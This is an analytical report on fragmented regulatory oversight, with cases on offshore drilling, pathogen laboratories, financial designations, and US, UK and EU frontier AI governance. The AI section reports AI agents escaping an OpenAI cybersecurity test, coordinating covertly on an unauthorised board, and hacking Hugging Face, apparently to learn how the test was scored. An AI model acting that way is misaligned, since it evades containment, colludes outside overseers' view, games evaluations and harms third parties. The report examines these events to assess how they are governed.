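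The Interior Department had created the agency in 1982, after an inquiry found that the Geological Survey was doing a poor job of collecting oil and gas royalties. Giving one agency responsibility for leasing, revenue and safety was meant to fix that failure. It solved the accounting problem but put safety under managers with other priorities.

This conflict was inside a single agency, so better coordination between agencies would not have removed it. A director responsible for both revenue and safety can sacrifice some safety without anyone outside noticing. If separate agencies handle the two tasks, a safety official has no revenue target to meet and can object openly. In May 2010, before the commission reported, the Interior Secretary decided to split the agency into three, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. The commission wanted to go further and give the safety agency a director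 with engineering expertise and a fixed term, to limit political pressure.

Carrigan, who studied this history in detail, doubts that combining the jobs in one agency explains the disaster. Later evidence partly supports him. In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau's reorganisation had not solved long-standing problems with investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. Separating the agencies gave safety its own leadership, but it did not automatically provide engineers or better rules. The leasing and safety bureaus also had to coordinate work that one organisation had previously done.

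A second regulator, the Coast Guard, was already responsible for the Deepwater Horizon as a vessel. Because the rig was registered in the Marshall Islands, the Coast Guard relied largely on inspections arranged by that country. It also focused much more on the rig than on the well, so its oversight provided little protection against drilling mistakes.

### Laboratories that nobody counted

After someone mailed letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the US government spent heavily on research into dangerous pathogens. Agencies, universities and companies built many high-containment laboratories, which operate at biosafety level 3 or 4. Level 3 is for pathogens such as anthrax that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease. Level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola that are often fatal and may have no treatment.

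Each federal agency paid for the high-containment laboratories it thought it needed. The Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that nobody had worked out how many the country needed or how much risk they created together. The office surveyed 12 federal departments and agencies, including Defense and Agriculture. None was responsible for tracking all the laboratories, and none knew how many there were.

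The gap existed because federal law regulated the pathogens and not the buildings. The Departments of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture jointly control a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do the most damage. The health department, through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), covers those that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture, through its plant and animal health service (APHIS), covers those that threaten crops and livestock. A laboratory can register with either department for agents that threaten both people and animals. Institutions must register before they possess a select agent, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before the first registration and at each renewal, normally every three years.

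A laboratory without select agents did not have to register. CDC officials believed they knew of every level 4 laboratory, since nobody would pay for one without planning to use such agents. But GAO pointed out that a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, could legally operate without registering if it tested its equipment with harmless substitutes and used only inactivated samples. The CDC officials admitted they did not know how many unregistered level 3 laboratories there were. Intelligence officials worried that a scientist could take a tiny sample from a registered laboratory and grow it in an unregistered one. They would want a full list of laboratories if they had to trace another anthrax attack.

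Even in the part of the field that the CDC did oversee, laboratories grew much faster than its resources.

| CDC select agent programme | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories in them | 415 | 1,362 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to about 49. The strain on inspectors grew somewhat less than that, because they visit whole institutions, and the number of institutions per inspector rose only from 6 to about 9. Nobody had studied whether the quality of inspections suffered.

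Much of the system also depended on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent. The university did not tell the CDC until the next year, after a campaign group asked for its records. The CDC then stopped all of the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The penalty was severe enough to encourage honest reporting, but the CDC learned of this case only because of the group's request.

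GAO also examined a 2007 accident in Britain. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. A government institute and a vaccine company shared the site and had not agreed on who should pay to replace the drains. The ministry that licensed and inspected the laboratories was also an important customer of the institute. Britain later moved the inspections to its Health and Safety Executive, which did not have this conflict.

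The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the president's national security adviser name one body to assess the need for high-containment laboratories and the risks of building more. It did not propose merging the two departments' programmes. Keeping a list of the laboratories could have filled this gap, and would have been far easier than reorganising the regulators.

### The accidents of 2014

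In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live bacteria. The staff thought they had killed the bacteria, but their method was unreliable. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none fell ill. On 1 July, scientists clearing out a Food and Drug Administration storeroom near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Only two laboratories in the world are supposed to have the virus, and no inventory had recorded these vials.

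The Department of Agriculture had discovered another error in May. A CDC laboratory had sent the department what was meant to be a mild strain of bird flu for an experiment, and the chickens that received it died. The department's scientists found that a much deadlier strain, H5N1, had contaminated the sample, and they told the CDC laboratory. The CDC's leaders didn't learn of the contamination until more than six weeks later. A second agency had caught a mistake that the first had missed, much as Landau hoped, but only because it was using the material. The delay happened because staff within the CDC failed to pass on the information, which no agreement between the departments would have prevented.

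The accidents were especially awkward for the CDC because it also regulated other organisations' laboratories. APHIS investigated the anthrax incident instead, and found many violations. Having another agency available to investigate is an advantage of dividing the programme between two departments, since a single agency that both ran and regulated laboratories would have had to investigate itself or call in outsiders.

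On 11 July the CDC announced that it had stopped shipping dangerous biological material from its high-containment laboratories while it reviewed its procedures. Five days later, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, GAO reported that the federal government had still not put one body in charge of planning and oversight for all such laboratories, nearly five years after this was first recommended.

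In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. The laboratory used radiation to kill the bacteria and then tested whether the bacteria were dead, but neither step was reliable. Nearly 200 laboratories received the samples, directly or from one another. They all relied on the same faulty process, so this was a common-cause failure that spread further with each additional recipient.

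GAO reviewed the select agent programme again in 2017 and found that it was not fully independent, because the two departments running it also ran laboratories that it inspected. The departments had reduced this conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories, but had not formally examined what risks remained. They also had no joint strategic plan and no plan for the staff they would need. They had run the programme together for about fifteen years, so they could clearly cooperate on daily work, but they had done much less to decide jointly which risks deserved most attention.

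### Risky research and a proposed board

Some experiments, often called gain-of-function research by biologists, make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve. The departments that fund these experiments have also decided whether they are safe enough to fund. In 2023, GAO found that the health department's policy was too vague about which projects needed a special review. In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy for all federal funding agencies, to take effect a year later.

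On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 federal policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready, and ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy with other agencies. It had 90 days to revise the rules for companies that make DNA to order, and 180 days to propose how to govern research without federal money, including any laws that might be needed. A scientist or institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

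The order was unusually clear about who had to do what and by when, so agencies had less excuse to wait for one another. But the deadlines for replacing the DNA and research policies passed in August and September 2025 without new policies. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health had told researchers to suspend dozens of projects, including work on tuberculosis, while the definition of dangerous research was still in dispute. A presidential order can stop work almost immediately, but agencies still have to agree on detailed rules before anyone knows what may resume.

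The part about privately funded research may have been the most important. An interagency committee had found in 1977 that no law clearly covered such research, and the select agent rules cover only listed pathogens. A company could therefore still use its own money to do some risky experiments with little federal oversight, and only Congress can fully close that gap.

Senator Rand Paul proposed a different solution in the Risky Research Review Act, which he introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, after the first version expired. The bill would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board with nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. No federal agency could fund high-risk research on pathogens without the board's approval.

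This would require concurrence instead of consultation, and it would take the final decision away from agencies that want the research done. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest. Scientists have objected that a broad definition of high-risk research could delay ordinary medical work, and a board that expects blame for an accident but no credit for a vaccine may well refuse too much. The board would also control only federal funding, so it would not cover private research. It would not keep track of every laboratory, which is the job GAO described in 2009.

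### When a council can bind

Most of the bodies in these cases could only advise or persuade. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's one strong power is to designate a large nonbank financial company as a threat to the financial system, which puts the company under Federal Reserve supervision. This power was meant to prevent a gap in supervision like the one before the 2008 crash, when the insurer American International Group (AIG) had no supervisor who understood the risks it was taking. AIG's rescue required more than $180 billion in government commitments.

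The council can designate a company only if at least two-thirds of its ten voting members agree, including the Treasury Secretary. Requiring the secretary's vote makes the council more likely to miss a dangerous company. Suppose each member independently fails to recognise a dangerous company 10% of the time. Under a plain two-thirds rule, the council would miss about 1.3% of dangerous companies. With the secretary's vote required, it would miss about 10.7%, slightly more than the secretary would miss deciding alone.

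The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. GE Capital then cut its assets by more than half by selling businesses, and the council ended its designation in June 2016. That is probably the best evidence that the power to designate companies worked, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to shrink its lending business.

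MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation. The council had argued that the law required it to consider what would happen if MetLife got into serious trouble, not how likely that was. Collyer found that the council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was, and had abandoned this without explanation. She also found that it had assumed large losses to other firms without properly estimating them, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

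The council could have avoided some of these errors by following its guidance or openly changing it. The demand for estimates is a greater problem for anyone trying to prevent a rare catastrophe. Very few giant insurers had failed, so there was little data from which to calculate a probability. If courts insist on a well-supported figure, a council may be unable to act until after the kind of disaster it exists to prevent. Without that requirement, though, it could impose large costs on a company merely by describing a frightening scenario.

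The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under the Trump administration. The council also released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, which left none of the four companies designated. In 2019 the council adopted guidance that made new designations harder. It would first look for risky activities across the industry, and before designating a company it would consider how likely the company was to fail and whether the benefits of designation justified the costs. The council dropped those requirements in 2023, under President Biden.

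The council can bind companies but has much less power over its own members. It can recommend that a regulator adopt stricter rules, and the regulator must do so or explain in writing why not. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission could not agree on reforms to money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council then proposed its own recommendations, and the commission adopted reforms in 2014. The threat of a public recommendation seems to have helped, though the commission might have acted anyway.

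With binding power, the council could close a gap in oversight without asking Congress each time, but its decisions could be overturned in court and depended on who led the Treasury. A company could wait for a more sympathetic administration, but safety rules for a technology with catastrophic risks would need to remain in force when administrations change.

### What auditors recommend

GAO based its list of good practices for agencies that work together on its audits, academic research and interviews with officials. The 2023 version has eight practices: agencies should define the outcomes they want, make someone accountable for progress, overcome differences in culture, maintain leadership, make each agency's role clear, include everyone relevant, share money and information, and put their agreements in writing and keep them up to date.

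Several of these practices would have helped in the cases above. If agencies had shared information, Homeland Security might have learned of the plant in West, Texas. Clear roles would have made someone responsible for counting laboratories. The working group set up after the West explosion followed much of the advice. It had named leaders, a written plan and regular contact with state officials, but it still could not get ammonium nitrate onto the main federal lists.

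Auditors have used GAO's practices for years, but audits don't test whether the practices prevent accidents. An auditor can check that two agencies have a written agreement and meet regularly. Finding out whether this made a dangerous plant safer would require comparing plants or agencies with and without such practices. The advice is also mostly for agencies that want to cooperate and have enough power between them. It helps much less when one agency hopes the other will fail, or when the hazard is outside both mandates.

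Inquiries have a similar limitation because they usually begin with a disaster. If 90% of hazardous sites had several regulators, the rest had one, and all were equally likely to have an accident, investigators would find several regulators in 90% of accidents. They could easily conclude that divided oversight was the cause. To test that conclusion, they would also need to examine sites without accidents.

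By March 2014, 1,351 American sites were known to hold large amounts of ammonium nitrate because they had reported it to Homeland Security. They were under much the same federal rules as the plant in West, Texas. Hardly any had exploded, but that is not very reassuring. If each site had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding each year, there would be an explosion about every seven years on average, and nearly all of the sites would never have had one.

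Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a warning look more obvious than it did at the time. In West, the wooden bins now stand out in the file, but before the fire an inspector might have had hundreds of sites to consider, many with hazards that looked worse.

Successes leave fewer records than failures, since an accident prevented by better rules leaves nothing to investigate. In May 2014, a fire broke out at another ammonium nitrate store, in Athens, Texas. Firefighters who knew about the explosion in West moved people away and let the building burn. It did not explode, and nobody was hurt. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board discussed the fire as an example of lessons learned, but only because it was already investigating West.

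## United States oversight of frontier AI from 2023 to December 2026

No American law puts one agency in charge of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Presidents have divided oversight among existing agencies, mostly by executive order. An order can take effect quickly, but the next president can cancel it.

### The 2023 order and its repeal

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading developers to promise to test their models before releasing them, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a law on defence production to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also gave many departments tasks in their own fields. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside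 its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A follow-up memorandum in October 2024 divided the testing among agencies. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* reports that the memorandum made the institute the official contact for companies and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The Energy Department had to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological dangers. In November 2024 the institute also began leading a task force in which defence, energy, homeland security and health officials could test models together while each department kept its own experts.

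President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. According to BNO News' *Trump signs order creating national “Genesis Mission” for AI research* (2025), he also removed federal testing requirements for companies. The institute and its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

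Federal cybersecurity had problems with both coordination and staffing. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, told a conference in October 2025 that there had been "no single coordinating authority" in the past, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that helps defend civilian networks, was also short of staff, which coordination alone could not fix. TechTarget's *News brief* quotes a memo from that autumn in which CISA's acting director put vacancies at about 40% in key areas.

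### Mythos and a postponed order

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would be too dangerous. The Treasury Department was among the first to react, although it had hardly been involved in AI policy before. Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to Horizon's June 2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Unlike the agencies in Buzbee's theory, the Treasury had a reason not to wait for others, because it was already responsible for the security of the banks. A danger that didn't fall on any one agency's clients might not have prompted any agency to act.

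On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models before public release. Together with earlier agreements, this meant CAISI had agreements with the leading American developers. A few days later the notice disappeared from CAISI's website. Gold, citing unnamed people familiar with the events, reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August 2026) that the White House asked CAISI to remove the notice, saying it would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign.

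The White House was apparently ready to sign that order in late May and had invited the heads of AI companies, but abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to Horizon, press reports attributed the delay to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Unlike the May draft, it requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary.

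### What the June order does

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026) on 2 June. It gives the main tasks to different agencies.

| Task | Who does it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
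| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA, and other defence officials as appropriate |
| Run a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Issue binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems | Homeland Security, through CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director |

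The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. It is part of the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This release comes before the public one, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days, although Government Executive (2026) describes the process as a review before public release.

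Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly prohibits using its framework to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. If the NSA tested a model and found it alarming, the framework would not give anyone the power to stop its release.

The NSA is the lead agency, and its director consults other officials but doesn't need their consent to designate a model. Commerce is consulted on the design of the test but not on individual designations. Commerce's CAISI, which already had agreements to test the leading companies' models, therefore has no guaranteed role.

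The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework. CAISI's wider mandate includes biological risks, so its voluntary tests might catch such a model, but the order doesn't require anyone to look for one. Horizon notes that cyber officials took the lead because Mythos was a cyber problem, and that a similar advance in biology would probably bring in different agencies.

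Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold. The public also won't get to comment, as it would with an ordinary regulation. Keeping a test's details secret is reasonable if attackers could learn from them what to try, but it makes mistakes in the test harder for outsiders to find. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

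The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out of the framework, but Levi and colleagues think those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other developers' covered models. This could make the framework harder to refuse even if the law does not change.

Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) give 1 August as the deadline for designing the framework. Later that month, a White House official told CNN that work with industry on implementing it was continuing. People familiar with the matter said that companies were still unsure which models the government would review.

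### A veto from an older law

The government did have one way to stop a model, through export controls, which restrict what foreigners may buy or use. Within weeks of the order, Commerce used them to limit foreign access to a frontier model. According to Gold, officials feared that users could get around the safeguards on Mythos and a public version, Fable, and the restriction forced Anthropic to withdraw both. Anthropic replied that the government was overreacting and had no sound technical basis for its decision. The two sides later settled the matter, and the company released the models.

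This was a much stronger measure than anything in the June framework, and it came from a department that the order had given only a minor role. It also shows that an old law can be awkward to apply to a new technology. Export law governs who gets a product, so it doesn't specify how a developer should test a model or which safeguards are good enough before release. Officials used it after Anthropic had already launched the models, much as the Food and Drug Administration can remove food that is already on sale. Export law would also do little about a danger that stayed inside the United States.

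### CAISI's position

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was limiting CAISI's work. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded with a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The letter refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd asked both officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish what it could. CAISI's published tests had, for example, found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which American businesses could then avoid.

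Gold's sources said that the White House had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and had kept it out of interagency meetings. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others thought that only CAISI had suitable staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would hinder testing. Other proposals would have moved CAISI to another department or into the White House.

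The White House disputed the general picture. An official told CNN that the president's team was "working closely together to balance innovation and security in AI policymaking". Administration officials also defended spreading the work across departments because AI affects so many industries. Neither reply explains why CAISI could not attend the meetings, a claim that rests on CNN's unnamed sources. But the order gives CAISI's department a small role, so it is plausible that CAISI had lost influence.

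CAISI also had only about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute had about three times as many staff. CAISI had no permanent director, and Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August to ask why.

Horizon describes the NSA as having some of the government's strongest cyber talent, and the agency can test a model against classified knowledge of real attacks. CAISI can publish results, work on biological as well as cyber risks, and deal with companies that might be wary of an intelligence agency. If the two agencies used different methods, each might catch dangerous models that the other missed. But officials were debating which agency should do the testing, and the June order settled part of that question without requiring CAISI to provide a second opinion.

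### The Defense Department's own dispute

Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its ban on the military using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In August a federal court ruled that the Defense Department must remove the designation, although a related case was still pending. Meanwhile the White House was working closely with Anthropic, and Trump told the news site Axios that he no longer considered the company a national security threat.

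One part of the government was therefore treating Anthropic as a danger while another relied on its cooperation. The June order made this more awkward, because Anthropic would have to volunteer its most sensitive models to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the department it was fighting in court. A developer might reasonably hesitate to do that, even if the NSA's testers had nothing to do with the dispute.

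### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

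METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, whose main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their models had also hacked real systems.

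Several agencies had a claim to respond:

- The FBI leads federal investigations of computer break-ins.
- CISA could help other organisations defend themselves against similar attacks.
- The Treasury's new clearinghouse was supposed to coordinate repairs to flaws like those the agents might have used.
- The NSA could assess the model's cyber capabilities if OpenAI volunteered it, and CAISI could do so under its existing agreement.
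- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could examine whether the company's conduct had been unfair or deceptive to consumers.

Each of these agencies could deal with part of the problem, such as the crime, the flaws or the model, but none had a clear duty to ensure that developers contained dangerous tests. The June framework offered little protection because the government normally gets access shortly before release, and these agents escaped during testing. Federally funded laboratories that work with engineered organisms have to follow containment rules, but developers had no comparable federal rules for testing AI models.

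Criminal law is also an uncertain remedy. The June order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. But the main computer-crime statute mainly covers people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that companies could be liable when their agents exceed their permissions, but notes that a 2021 Supreme Court decision complicates such cases.

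The detailed accounts published in August came from three private organisations, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board could investigate the explosion in West, Texas, without needing the company's goodwill, but no federal body has the job of investigating AI incidents.

### An accord without legal force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that they are voluntary.

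This is self-regulation with government encouragement. It could still do some good, since an outside auditor may find problems that managers would rather ignore, and employees can cite a public promise when they raise concerns. But the nuclear industry's self-inspection worked partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down. An AI company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of government contracts, while its competitors may gain by moving faster.

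On the same day, Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The new term therefore appears in the names of several later bodies, but it doesn't mean they deal only with a future, more powerful kind of AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Hegseth are members, while Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

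According to press reports of its charter, the Force will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water. It will also consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would have entitled officials to prompt information about the July attack.

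The Force must report to Trump and his chief of staff within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will recommend ways to improve the government's response under existing authority, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Trump created the Force without a new statute, so it has no new statutory power over developers or agencies. Clayton's powers over the intelligence agencies don't let him direct Commerce, the Treasury or CISA, so his influence over them depends on the president's support. That support may be enough to settle a dispute such as the one between CAISI and the NSA, because the president can dismiss the officials involved, but not to make a company submit a model or delay a release.

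Democrats concentrated on this weakness. Representative Lori Trahan said that the plan lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was unclear whether he could set safety standards or review advanced models. Trump has suggested that no new regulation is necessary because the criminal and civil justice system can already deal with bad conduct. That might work against fraud, but the courts would punish those responsible for a catastrophe only after it had happened.

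The four leaders are also an odd choice for such a broad remit. None comes from the Treasury or CISA, which share the main tasks under the June order, or from Commerce or the health department. These agencies may still take part in the work, but an early discussion among the four leaders would include nobody from CAISI or the agencies that know most about epidemics.

Ferguson's position raises a different problem, a conflict between roles similar to the one the Atomic Energy Commission had. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Four days later Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, became one of the leaders of the Force, which is meant to keep America ahead in AI. His involvement could give the Force useful knowledge of how companies behave. But companies may be less open with the Force if they suspect that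 the FTC will use what they reveal. Dropping the investigation could also look like a favour to the industry, even if the evidence was weak.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, although the attorney general's memorandum creating it is dated 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's jobs include organising criminal and civil cases about AI, stopping investigations from interfering with one another, recommending priorities and serving as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

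The task force's members come from the FBI and from divisions such as criminal law, national security and antitrust. If the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, prosecutors can skip this step in an emergency, and it is not supposed to slow cases down. This is a sensible arrangement for a department with many separate offices because, for instance, it makes two prosecutors less likely to investigate the same hackers without knowing it.

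The need for such a task force inside a single department also supports Freeman and Rossi's warning that merging agencies moves coordination problems without ending them. But the task force mainly addresses misuse, including attacks by foreign states, crime and fraud. The July breach began with a company's own test, and no outsider had told the agents to attack. The department will issue guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures, which may encourage developers to supervise agents more closely, but the department can't set technical rules for containing agents.

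### A joint warning about cryptography

The clearest success of coordination came on 2 December, when the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said jointly that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Banks, hospitals and governments depend on cryptography, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they urged government and industry to upgrade their systems faster, according to The Paypers (2026).

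Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research, produced with an internal Claude model, on a theoretical attack against the mathematics behind two new American standards for post-quantum cryptography. The attack would need a quantum computer, which this type of cryptography is meant to resist. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports. The agencies did not say which discoveries or systems they had in mind, so their statement may have concerned something else as well.

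The NSA gave the operators of national security systems a list of steps, such as recording where they use vulnerable cryptography and planning to replace equipment that they can't update, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The White House budget office had already set deadlines for civilian agencies, whose most important systems were due to make the main changes by the end of 2030 and 2031. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice on the same day, as La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports. Most people responsible for a computer system therefore heard the same basic advice from the government and their suppliers.

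The agencies' messages still differed a little. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". This is consistent with the joint statement, since a serious future threat need not be immediate or widespread. The NSA was writing for people who protect secrets that spies may steal now and decode years later. But the difference in wording could easily have left an ordinary business unsure how worried to be.

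Coordination was relatively easy here. The agencies wanted the same outcome, none had to give up power, and NIST had already published the new standards. The companies came forward voluntarily and didn't have to delay a product. The joint statement set no deadline or technical requirement. This case is good evidence that the agencies can assess a discovery together and give consistent advice, but much weaker evidence that they could agree to stop a profitable model. Whether the advice prevents any harm depends on how quickly organisations replace their systems, which will take years.

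### What one agency could have fixed

A single agency with all the powers that these agencies held in 2026 would probably have avoided some of that year's confusion. Developers would have known whom to call, and the agency would have been less likely to treat Anthropic as a threat and a partner at the same time. It might also have combined the NSA's cyber knowledge with CAISI's work on other risks. But the delay was at least partly a failure to decide, because the NSA, CAISI and Hegseth all answered to Trump, who could have settled their disagreements without a reorganisation.

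Without a new law, a merged agency still could not have required a developer to submit every frontier model for testing, contain its experiments or report an escape. It also would have had no general power to stop a dangerous release, only tools designed for other purposes, such as export controls. Two bipartisan bills on AI safety were moving through Congress in August, but neither had become law when CNN reported on them.

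The voluntary framework also creates a gap like the one in the redundancy models. If developers don't submit some dangerous models for testing, adding CAISI as a second tester would not help detect them. A law requiring every developer to submit its models could close this gap, but detecting a dangerous model would still protect the public only if someone then stopped its release.

Merging the agencies would not have solved their lack of money and staff. CAISI would still have had 30 people, and moving CISA into a larger agency would not have filled CISA's empty posts. Horizon says that CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon has an interest in reporting a shortage because it recruits people for government AI jobs, but the acting director's memo supports its account. A merged agency might save a little on administration, although it would probably spend its first months setting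 up offices, computer systems and new management, as Homeland Security did.

The rest was a political choice, since the administration could have asked Congress for a licensing law but instead rejected licensing in the June order. Defenders of that choice argue that a fixed system might soon be out of date and that strict rules could let China get ahead. The first argument is a good reason to let an agency revise its tests often, but not to make participation optional. The second is harder to answer, because nobody knows how much a 30-day review would slow American companies or how much harm a Chinese lead would do.

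The treatment of CAISI is the hardest case to classify. Divided authority allowed the White House to sideline one tester and favour another. But a single agency would also have depended on the White House, and if CAISI had been the government's only tester, officials who lost confidence in it would have had no other tester to send a model to.

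## Divided and central AI oversight in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union decided how to oversee AI before the American disputes of 2026. In 2023 Britain left existing regulators in charge and asked them to follow common principles. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, put a central office in charge of the most capable models and left most products that use AI to national authorities.

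### Britain's regulators and their forum

The British government's 2023 white paper set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. Each regulator was to apply them in its own field, so the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with automated lending. The policy created no new regulator or law. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the government wanted flexibility and innovation. The commentary, written at the time, also raised the possibility that some issues would fall outside every regulator's field.

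To reduce that danger, the white paper promised a central support function inside government. Its staff would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks no regulator covered, and check whether regulators were interpreting the principles consistently. In 2024 the government added £10 million to help regulators build expertise and asked them to publish their plans. But officials in the central function could not order an independent regulator to open an investigation or give it a power that Parliament had withheld.

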